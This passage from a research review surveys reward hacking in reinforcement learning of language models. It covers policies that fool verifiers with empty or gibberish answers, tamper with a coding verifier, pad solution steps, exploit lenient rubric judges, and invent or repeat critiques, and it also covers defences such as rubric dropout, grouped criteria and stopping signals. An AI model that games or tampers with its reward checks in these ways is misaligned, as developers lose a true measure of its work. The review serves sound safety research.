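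To track true quality, the researchers had GPT-4o grade the policy's answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. In a separate test, they gave the verifiers fake answers, such as stray symbols, gibberish and unsupported claims to be correct. The table shows the highest success rate among six kinds of fake answer. It also shows how many correct answers each verifier recovered after the rules had rejected them, and the policy's accuracy on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

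| Second verifier | Reasons before its verdict | Correct answers recovered | Best fake accepted | Training reward left GPT-4o's | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (rules only) | – | – | – | No | 15.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Yes | 49% | 25.5% | No | 20.4% |
| The same model, fine-tuned as a verifier | Yes | 62% | 35.0% | Near step 450 | 17.8% |
| General-Verifier (1.5B) | Yes | 86% | 28.5% | No | 18.4% |
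| xVerify-3B | No | 78% | 1.1% | No | 21.7% |

Fine-tuning made the second verifier more accurate on ordinary answers but worse as a reward. Near step 450 the reward it gave surged, while GPT-4o's score for the same policy then fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or long meaningless text. The best checkpoint averaged 55.6% on six maths tests, compared with 55.0% using rules alone and 57.3% using the verifier without fine-tuning.

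The exploit appeared again in two other settings. On a harder maths dataset, the rewards separated around step 400, and the policy's best average was 55.5%, below the 58.7% it reached with rules alone. On general science questions, the rewards separated around step 200. The policy scored 35.9% on a graduate-level test, slightly below its 36.4% before training, while training with rules alone raised its score to 41.4%.

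The run with xVerify-3B showed no sign of reward hacking, and the verifier's reward never differed from GPT-4o's by more than 0.004. xVerify-3B is a discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict directly, while the others are generative and write out their reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning makes a verifier easier to manipulate, and they recommend discriminative verifiers for training.

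The recommendation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. Only one of the three generative verifiers failed, and General-Verifier, which is also fine-tuned, did not. xVerify-3B is twice the size of the others and had different training data, so it differs in more than the form of its output. Its run also ended about 100 steps after the fine-tuned verifier had failed.

Giving direct verdicts is not enough to make a judge resist fakes. Qwen2.5-72B gave direct verdicts in Zhao and colleagues' tests and still accepted two thirds of the empty responses. The judges that resisted fakes in both studies gave direct verdicts and had also been trained on large numbers of labelled answers.

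A healthy run does not prove that a verifier is safe. Zhao and colleagues found one content-free phrase that General-Verifier accepted on 87% of competition maths questions, yet Huang and colleagues' policy never exploited it. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the verifier that had not been fine-tuned. Luck could also explain this, since the ten repeated runs varied so much.

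### Exploits of programs

Policies can exploit verifiers that are not language models. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic task in which the policy had to find a rule that explained a set of labelled examples. The checker tested only whether the output assigned the right labels, so the policy could list the labels instead of finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. In training, the true reward levelled off from about step 250 while the proxy reward kept rising, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a ten-point scale. Also testing each answer on a structurally identical version of the problem kept the gap near zero.

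In one coding experiment in the survey, the policy could edit its verifier. Its early attempts to overwrite the verifier failed, and it went back to solving problems, but later it tried again and succeeded. By the end, Phi-4-mini was tampering in 99.9% of its attempts and solving 1.2% of the problems. This return to tampering was most likely when honest solutions seldom earned a reward.

A policy can also learn to tamper from the examples it is trained on before reinforcement learning. In another experiment, six models first learned from worked solutions, 1.2% of which contained tampering. Two began tampering within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to tamper, and their true reward levelled off.

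### Leaky tests that did little harm

Zhang's main experiment, published in July 2026, is the best evidence that a policy can collect undeserved reward without becoming noticeably worse. Zhang used the existing errors in a real test suite instead of planting them. MBPP, a widely used set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and many wrong programs pass them. A later project added about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 of the tasks for 400 steps, rewarding it with the original tests in one set of runs and with the extra tests in the other. Both sets used the same five seeds, and Zhang graded both with the extra tests on 292 held-out tasks.

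Zhang preregistered the main comparison and set 1.5 points as the largest loss that would count as harmless. The original tests gave 8.37 points more training reward, but the policies trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower on the held-out tasks. With 95% confidence, the true loss was below 0.75 points.

This result is reassuring, but less so than it would seem from the 0.20 alone, because training improved held-out performance by only about two points in either case. A loss of 0.75 would be roughly a third of that gain. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also stayed within the limit.

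Zhang classified all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extra tests and found that 48% were definitely wrong, so their reward was undeserved. Many of the others failed because the extra tests rejected acceptable code or used invalid inputs.

One reason these errors did so little damage is that the policy already made them before training. Zhang sampled fresh programs from the untrained models on 11 of the most persistent leaks and kept only those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On nine of the 11, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among those from training. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, with no clear trend.

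The reward also did not favor wrong programs over correct ones, because GRPO reinforces every accepted program in a group equally. Wrong programs get all of the positive signal only when every accepted program in the group is wrong, which happened in 11.9% of the groups with at least one accepted program in the Qwen runs.

Even those groups gave the policy nothing general to learn. A gap in one task's tests lets a wrong program earn a reward on that task, but the same program is useless elsewhere. A content-free opening can earn a reward on almost any question, so training reinforces the same habit across prompts. The wrong programs varied even within a task. On the largest recurring leak, all 55 definitely wrong programs were different. A search of the false positives found no sign of deliberate tricks such as tampering with the tests.

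Zhang also trained the DeepSeek and Llama models for longer, running 800 steps with three seeds each, and found no increase in groups whose only accepted programs were wrong. The test could have detected a modest rise for DeepSeek, but for Llama it would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time.

The average may hide some harm. On held-out tasks whose own tests were leaky, the Qwen policies trained with the original tests ended 1.6 points behind. The DeepSeek policies trained with those tests ended 1.4 points ahead, and neither comparison was in the registered plan. A larger limitation is that these models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and wrote short functions. A stronger policy might learn to write code for the visible tests alone.

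Zhang also showed that a developer can locate the leaks before training by sampling only 16 programs per task. The leakiness of each task's tests, estimated from these samples, had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the undeserved reward the policy later earned on that task. Repairing the 18 worst test suites out of 250 would remove about half of the undeserved reward.

### What separates collapse, plateau and harmless inflation

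Training reward can rise in all three outcomes. The outcomes differ in how much of the task the policy must still do to earn a false positive, and in how many prompts the same trick works on.

In the runs that collapsed, the policy produced the exploit instead of an answer. An empty output or an introductory phrase takes no skill and can pass on many questions, so once such outputs dominate, the reward no longer depends on any ability the developer wants. The run with the fine-tuned verifier collapsed this way after about 450 steps of apparently normal training.

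Accuracy levels off when the exploit still requires part of the task. The logic policy never found the rule, but it had to work out the right labels in order to list them. The planted opening word in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiment had a similar effect, because the policy still did ordinary arithmetic after it. In both cases the policy kept some skill at the task, but the reward did little to improve it further.

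No single trick worked across tasks when the tests were leaky. The policy still had to write a program that passed several tests, and correct programs earned as much reward as wrong ones that passed, so its real ability kept improving.

The timing of the gap between proxy and true reward helps distinguish these cases. In Zhang's runs, false positives accounted for a steady share of the reward from the first steps, as expected if the model was already making those mistakes. In Huang and colleagues' runs, the two rewards agreed for hundreds of steps before separating, which suggests that the policy had learned something new. A small gap early in training therefore does not guarantee a small gap later. The choice of verifier does not determine the outcome either, since five of ten runs that used the same judge and differed only in their random seed collapsed.

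## How policies game rubric graders

A policy trained on a rubric can earn undeserved reward in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the answer does not meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be bad because the rubric left something out. A May 2026 study by Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measures the two separately.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They did four runs, one for each combination of subject and training judge, and compared the judges' verdicts with those of a reference panel made up of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In science, the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, matched the panel on only 75.8% of criteria, and 19.8% of all its verdicts credited a criterion that the panel rejected. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, matched the panel on about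 92% of criteria in both subjects.

### The exploitation rate

Every 25 steps, the policy answered the same 300 test prompts in its subject, and the training judge and the panel graded the answers. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge credits it now but did not at the previous checkpoint.

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly credited criteria

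Here is an invented example with five criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Credited at last checkpoint | Credited now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Yes | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| B | 3 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |
| C | 2 | No | Yes | 3 of 3 |
| D | 4 | No | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| E | 1 | No | Yes | 0 of 3 |

Criterion A is an old error, so the formula excludes it. The other four criteria have a total weight of 10. All three panel members reject B and E, which have a combined weight of 4, so the rate is 40%. Also counting D, which two of the three members reject, would double the rate to 80%.

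With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine, as mentioned earlier, and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge using larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate again started near 39% and climbed by about 25 points.

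The formula counts only new credits, so a rate of 65% does not mean that most of the policy's reward was undeserved. In the weak medical run, the reward computed from the panel's verdicts rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. Once a policy has few real improvements left to make, a larger share of its new credits will be errors.

HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, served as an outside check. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain (the paper's text reports a quarter, but the loss calculated from its scores is 19%). The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and remained at 0.316 at step 450. Training with the weak judge still improved on the untrained policy, but the judge's reward did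 not indicate that training should have stopped at step 200.

### Three kinds of wrong credit

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence about what went wrong. The researchers grouped these sentences into three kinds of error, shown here with invented examples.

| Error | Share | Criterion | Answer that the judge credits |
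|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of a compound criterion is met | 36.0% | Recommends a blood test and a follow-up visit within two weeks | "You should have a blood test." |
| Implied content counts as stated | 34.6% | States that antibiotics do not work against viruses | "A cold clears up by itself, so you won't need antibiotics." |
| The topic matches but the claim does not | 29.4% | States that heating shifts this equilibrium towards the reactants | "Temperature affects the position of the equilibrium." |

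The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. In all three types, the judge is too lenient towards an answer that comes close. A stronger judge seems to require a closer match, but it still errs in the same direction. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the errors reflect general limits of rubric grading rather than the weaknesses of one model. Part of the similarity may come from their method, since they told GPT-5.4 to describe only the logical structure of each error, not its subject matter.

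The stable mix also suggests that the policy learned to write more answers that nearly meet criteria, rather than finding a single trick like the content-free openings other policies used. A developer therefore has no one phrase to block. Better instructions may not help much. The grading prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part of it was missing, yet the most common specific error, at 33%, was accepting an answer that missed one of two required parts.

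### When the rubric leaves something out

To test the rubrics themselves, the researchers compared the final policy from the strong medical run with the original model on 500 prompts. When the panel models used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

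| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, while less than 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of "contains something" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoids something" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%.

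The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers contained more false claims, apparently because they made more claims overall. For a given prompt, answers that met more of the "contains something" criteria tended to make more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of their claims that were false was not higher (−0.01).

However, the instructions for the judges without a rubric put the trained policy's style at a disadvantage. These judges had to pay special attention to factual errors and score a long list with several mistakes below a short, accurate answer, which is reasonable for medical advice. The reversal was also much smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. Among the prompts where judges with and without the rubric each had a clear winner, the judges without it preferred the original on 57%.

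A stronger training judge reduced this problem but did not remove it. In medicine, the overall rating dropped by 2.26 points with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it dropped by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running the panel at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs no judge at all. They call it the self-internalization gap:

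1. Show the policy the rubric along with the prompt, and have it write ten answers.
2. For each answer, calculate the average log-probability that the policy assigns to its tokens when it can see the rubric.
3. Calculate the same average for the same answer when the policy sees only the prompt.
4. Subtract the average in step 2 from the average in step 3, and average the result over all the answers and prompts.

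If the averages are −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, the gap is −0.3. If the average without the rubric later rises to −0.6, the gap shrinks to −0.1, which means the policy has become more likely to write such answers without seeing the rubric.

These answers are a useful target because the panel scores them well. In medicine, the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could see the rubric, while the policy in the weak medical run never passed 0.38 without it. A policy that learns to meet the rubric's criteria moves towards such answers, but one that learns only what the judge accepts may not.

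In each of the four runs, the gap had a correlation of between 0.91 and 0.97 with the panel's reward and peaked within 100 steps of it. Both peaked at step 250 in the weak medical run and at step 200 with the 14-billion-parameter policy. With the 32-billion-parameter policy, the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's reward. The training judge's reward always peaked at or near the end of the run. Across the three policy sizes, stopping where the gap peaked would have lowered panel reward by at most 0.13%, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping where the training judge's reward peaked. The gap is therefore an accurate signal, but stopping late lost little panel reward in these runs.

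This measure cannot reveal an incomplete rubric, because it compares the policy's answers with answers written with that rubric in view. In the strong medical run, the gap kept narrowing until the end, yet the resulting policy lost to the original model.

### Whether the panel is a fair standard

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the panel with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each subject. They used macro-F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and is 100 when two graders always agree. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, close to the 81.3 that two experts scored against each other in *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks.

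GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and 80.1 against the same experts, about as well as the panel checking it. There is therefore little reason to assume the panel is right when the two disagree, and the 15% to 28% exploitation rate in the strong runs may include many cases where the training judge was correct. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and 74.5, so the panel's comparison is more reliable in the weak runs. The experts graded answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison with experts does not cover answers from a policy optimized against a judge.

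The panel may be too strict. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because they count a credit as wrong only when all three members reject it. But in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three language-model judges were stricter than human experts about whether an answer met a rubric item, probably because they treated partial fulfilment differently. Partial fulfilment was the largest category of wrong credit in the Scale AI runs, and experts might have allowed some of those credits. In the co-scientist study, the judges' majority vote matched the experts' overall preference between two answers only 69.2% of the time, which is a reason for caution about the verdicts given without a rubric.

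Using three judges does not solve this if they make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model judges was less accurate than the best comparable judge on every dataset, by up to 14.7 points. A policy can also learn to fool judges it was never trained against. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which policies trained with reasoning judges produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge reserved for evaluation.

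The rise in the exploitation rate is therefore better evidence than its level. If the panel were equally strict throughout, every figure would be higher, but that alone would not make the rate climb with one training judge and stay flat with the other.

### Later replications

Another team at Scale AI found the same divergence with newer models. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the policy every 20 steps. On difficult HealthBench conversations, the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak. Every answer late in that run reached the length limit, so truncation may explain some of the fall.

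Their remedy is to ignore a random part of the rubric at each step. All the answers in a group face the same remaining criteria, so their rewards stay comparable, but a shortcut that satisfies one criterion is no longer rewarded every time. With about half the criteria dropped, Claude's average score over steps 400 to 600 rose from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, without any extra calls to the judge. But the peak score in medicine hardly changed, and the science policy still fell 16 points from its peak. The method mainly limits the damage from training too long, and a developer who can find the peak could also avoid that damage by stopping there. Each setting had only one run.

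Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together worked better.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric judge, each a bonus for a feature such as certain words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B exploited six of the eight biases, starting between steps 68 and 478. It tended to start sooner if the rewarded feature was already as common in good answers as in bad ones, and later if the feature was more common in bad ones. It began exploiting the bonus for certain words at step 116 on instruction-following tasks but only at step 460 on medical ones.

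### Missing criteria or the wrong sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal with different judges and three runs per setting, but explains it differently. After training on medical rubrics, Qwen3-4B's score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1. On a separate set of physicians' criteria, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In medicine, two judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 90% of decided pairs and the other in 1%. The reversal did not appear in writing, where both judges nearly always preferred the trained model.

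The researchers blame adding up the scores for each criterion, because an answer that leaves out the one decision that matters can earn the points back by adding easy extras. They tested this by editing the untrained model's answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9.

Their alternative is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose one group covers calling an ambulance, the reason for calling and what to do while waiting, and another covers diet, exercise and sleep. With equal weights, an answer that meets every criterion except calling the ambulance scores 5/6 when the criteria are summed but 1/2 when they are grouped.

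Grouping the original criteria raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9, and rewriting each group as a single description with an explicit condition for failure raised it to 36.8. Both scores were still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Making the answers 42% shorter had almost no effect, so length alone did not cause the low scores.

The same experiments also suggest that rubrics are incomplete. When the researchers kept the ordinary sum but added one criterion, which required the answer to stay in scope and suit the person asking, the score rose to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping. Using both remedies raised it to 43.1. The added criterion covers much the same thing as the physicians' criteria, so part of its gain may be specific to this test. Grouping has the weakness that it relies on the judge to enforce compound criteria, where the judges in the Scale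 AI study made the largest share of their errors.

### Rubrics that change during training

A developer can also repair the rubric as the policy finds its gaps. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote with the rubric in view. If a judge finds that the policy's answer exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds one that sets the whole reward to zero when violated. Otherwise, the judge turns the most important difference in quality between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

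In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only that the output be a script. The policy wrote a Python script. The judge then added a criterion requiring a broadcast script, not a programming script.

With a fixed rubric, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate against the reference answers peaked near step 100 and then declined. With CARE, it was still rising at step 300, when it reached 47%. CARE needed the reference answers. Frontier models agreed with 95.2% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when it had a reference answer and with 65.3% when it did not. With only the repair step and no references, the policy scored 77.4 on InfoBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 81.2 for a fixed rubric. A mistaken repair can punish good answers, and it does more harm when the criterion can cancel the whole reward.

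Repairs also take time to work. Each prompt came up about once every 94 steps, and a revised rubric had no effect until its prompt came up again. If a trick works on many prompts, the policy can keep using it on those whose rubrics nobody has repaired yet. *AMARIS* (2026) adds a memory of past loopholes and penalizes them more strongly if they return. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a similar system called DR Tulu, which keeps adding rules against exploits that appear in training.

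Other methods change the rubric because it no longer distinguishes between answers, which is a problem of ties more than of exploitation. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that have become uninformative, and *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) retrains the model that writes the rubrics.

When the rubric changes during training, rewards from different steps are no longer comparable. The training reward in CARE dipped around steps 100 and 200 as the policy faced stricter criteria, although its answers were improving overall. *RubricArmor* (2026) avoids this problem by repairing the rubric before training starts, but this cannot fix exploits that appear only later. A developer who changes the rubric during training needs a separate test that stays the same throughout.

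## How critics and step-level graders are gamed

A step-level grader, usually called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. Step scores and a critic's written assessment give the policy more information than a single verdict, but also more ways to earn undeserved reward. The policy can change how many steps it writes and how they sound without solving the problem. If the critic is also being trained, it can learn to write critiques that earn reward without being true.

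Developers want step scores mainly for hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) found that every answer sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy was wrong on 45.6% of prompts from MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 82.9% of prompts from a harder set. With GRPO, the policy learns nothing from these prompts if the reward depends only on the final answer, but step scores can still separate a promising attempt from a hopeless one.

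### Turning step scores into a reward

A process reward model usually reads the problem and the solution up to a given step, then scores that step. The developer has to combine these scores into a reward. Here is an invented example with three answers to one problem:

- a correct solution with three steps, each scored 0.9
- a wrong solution with ten steps, in which nine trivial steps score 0.95 each and one error in the middle scores 0.1
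- an opening sentence with no solution after it, scored 0.99

| Reward | Correct solution | Padded wrong solution | Opening only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | 2.70 | 8.65 | 0.99 |
| Average score | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Last step's score | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Product of the scores | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Lowest score | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

None of the five rules ranks the correct solution first. The sum favors padding, and the other four favor an answer that attempts nothing.

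In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) saw a policy exploit the sum of step scores. They trained a step grader on PRM800K, a set of human labels for steps in math solutions. Gupta and Joshi estimate that about 20% of its labels are wrong. When they used the grader to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training collapsed at training step 25. By step 80, the policy averaged about 30% on five math tests, down from 39.5% before training. The grader gave high scores to steps that contained only thinking about the problem and negative scores to mistakes in solving it, so the policy learned to write such thinking without solving the problem.

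Cheng and colleagues then gave every step up to the lowest-scoring one that lowest score as credit, and gave later steps no credit. Training stayed stable for more than 200 steps, and the best checkpoint averaged 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on final answers alone. But around training step 270, the policy began to produce irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or empty ones. The grader's input ends at the step being scored, so the score cannot reflect that no solution follows.

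Averaging step scores can reward either more steps or fewer. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that when 40% of the reward depended on the average step score, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. If three of four steps are correct, the average is 75%. Splitting one of the correct steps into five raises it to 87.5%, although the error is still there. When another version divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step. In a third exploit, the policy added a different problem to its answer. The grader assessed that problem instead and gave full marks, while accuracy on the test was close to zero.

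### How much of the reward was style

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a policy's reward came from its wording. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME 2024, using only a step grader's scores. When the reward was Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B's score for the last step, it rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never passed 4%, or about one of the 30 problems.

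The researchers then had the policy answer problems from AIME 2025 and rephrased its solutions without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average reward for the policy's solutions from 0.246 to 0.641, a gain of 0.395. Rephrasing lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472, a drop of 0.169, or 43% of that gain.

The other 57% remained after the solutions were reworded, but it is not evidence of better reasoning, because the policy still solved almost nothing. The 43% is approximate because the comparison does not include rephrased solutions from the untrained policy, which might have lost some reward too. That loss was probably small, since rephrasing rarely changed a score by more than 0.1 in a separate test of the grader's 7-billion-parameter version.

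With a second grader, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the reward was the lowest score it gave to any step of a solution. Within 100 training steps, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 while accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with the same sentence, a promise to solve it step by step.

The Qwen grader had withstood a direct attack. Tiwari and colleagues searched for 100-token sequences that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. On eight solutions not used in the search, the best sequence raised the Skywork grader's average score from 0.305 to 0.924, but the Qwen grader's average fell from 0.287 to 0.245. One likely reason is that the search could only add text to a flawed solution, and the solution's worst step still determined the score. The policy, by contrast, could omit the solution altogether.

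### A step grader in place of the answer check

Agrawal and colleagues compared policies trained on MATH with different rewards. One reward came from a program that checked the final answer. Another was the product of the step scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Their method, VeriGate, uses the answer check whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses step scores only when every answer is wrong. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, which contains grade-school word problems, and on MATH-500.

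| Policy | Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Answer check | 71.11% | 39.80% |
| 1.5B | Product of step scores | 31.16% | 14.20% |
| 1.5B | VeriGate | 72.10% | 41.60% |
| 7B | Answer check | 92.33% | 61.67% |
| 7B | Product of step scores | 92.00% | 61.00% |
| 7B | VeriGate | 92.33% | 62.33% |

The 71.11% and 31.16% figures come from two separately trained policies, so they do not describe one policy getting worse. The gap almost disappears with the larger policy, but size may not be the only reason. The researchers updated all the weights of the small policy but trained only a small set of added weights in the large one, which may have limited how much training could change it.

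The result also depends on the grader and the problems. With Math-Shepherd, which Agrawal and colleagues describe as a weaker grader, the small policy reached 36.2% on MATH-500 instead of 14.2%. When they trained only on problems the policy had failed every time, training on the product of the Qwen grader's step scores worked better than using the answer check, reaching 64.52% on GSM8K compared with 49.43%. Replacing the answer check with a step grader can greatly reduce accuracy, but a 40-point loss is not typical even within this study.

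A second grader helped show that a policy trained on the product of step scores was gaming the first. The policy's solutions averaged 0.508 with the first grader, Qwen, but only 0.033 with the second, Math-Shepherd. The wrong answers that scored well were longer than other wrong answers, had more steps and overused certain stock words. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.201 with Qwen and 0.142 with Math-Shepherd, a smaller gap. However, both policies were right less than 2% of the time in this comparison, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score did not mean more correct answers.

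VeriGate can also reward padding. When every answer in a group is wrong, it credits each step with the total score from that step to the end, then compares this with the average over all steps in the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same bonus to every step changes nothing, but extra steps do not affect every answer equally. Suppose two wrong solutions have two and six steps, and every step scores 0.8. The first step is worth 1.6 in the short solution and 4.8 in the long one, and the average over all eight steps is 2.4. Training then discourages both steps of the short solution and encourages the first three of the long one.

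A small number of known answers can also limit gaming. When Cheng and colleagues supplied the correct answer for a tenth of their problems, training with the lowest-score rule remained stable and the policy's average rose to 53.3%. This was 5.0 points higher than training on answers alone, but 4.5 of those points came from a single test with 40 problems. A run on another model with doubled step rewards collapsed at step 365. A few steps earlier, the answer check had begun to accept long, repetitive solutions that happened to end correctly. The step grader also missed them because its training data contained no such repetition.

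### Invented faults and blanket approval

A critic's reward determines when it should report a suspected fault, much as a judge's reward determines when it should give a verdict rather than abstain. If the critic isn't penalized for inventing faults, it should report every possible fault it can find. If the penalty is large, it should report only faults it has very high confidence in, and a critic that never reaches that confidence will approve everything.

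Rewarding a critic for agreeing with people can also teach it to approve everything when people approve most answers, for the same reason that unbalanced labels can teach a verifier to reject everything. A model that grades its own work has a further incentive to approve, as in the always-yes collapse described earlier.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off between missed and invented faults. OpenAI trained a critic, CriticGPT, on human ratings of its critiques, using programs into which people had inserted bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented more. Reviewers who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and invented fewer. The researchers could also sample many critiques and choose one using a score that included a bonus for each passage marked as faulty. A larger bonus favored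 critiques that caught more bugs but also raised more false alarms.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a critic model rewarded during training for matching critiques written by people. At first the reward was recall, the share of the human critic's points that the model also made. The model learned to write far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse.

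The researchers then switched to F1, which combines recall with precision, so the score drops when the model lists points that no human raised. If people found four faults and the model lists three of them plus two invented ones, its F1 is 67%.

Later in training, the model learned to get around this too by repeating the same critique. The reward for its critiques rose while the reward for its verdicts fell. Repetition probably raised the critique reward by increasing the share of points counted as correct. Suppose the model with three real faults and two invented ones lists each real one ten times, and every copy counts as a match. Then 30 of its 32 points are correct, and its F1 rises to 83%, although it has found nothing new. The researchers then changed the instructions for comparing critiques so that the comparison starts with a check for repeated arguments.

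Testing each reported fault externally is a stronger defense. Bottman and Oblomkov's code judges had to supply an input on which the program failed. In RLAC, a 2025 method, a critic suggests likely failures and an external check determines whether they are real. This removes the reward for inventing faults if the check is reliable.

### Rewarding a critique by the revision

Essays and research reports have no such test. In August 2026, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, proposed rewarding a critique according to whether it helps a particular policy improve its work:

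1. The policy writes a response, and the critic writes four critiques of it.
2. The policy revises the response four times, using a different critique each time.
3. A judge, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the task, the response, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique names a real weakness, whether the policy followed it, whether that aspect improved, and whether the result still fits the task.
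4. The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10, which is the critic's GRPO reward.

The policy trains to prefer revisions over its original responses, using pairs in which the judge favored the revision without seeing the critique. The critic and policy alternate training for three rounds.

A critique can be good in isolation but useless to the policy, which is the reason for looking at the revision. In one test, a 32-billion-parameter critic's advice on a martial-arts story scored 9.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 8.33 for an 8-billion-parameter critic. But the larger critic asked for a coordinated redesign of the whole story, and the policy followed its advice much less closely (3.50 compared with 8.75).

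Kim and colleagues also checked whether the critiques caused the improvement, because a second draft may be better even without one. On WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, the policy's first drafts averaged 72.33.

| Feedback for the second draft | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice every time | +1.01 |
| A trained critic's critique of some other response | +0.55 |
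| The trained critic's critique of this response | +2.78 |

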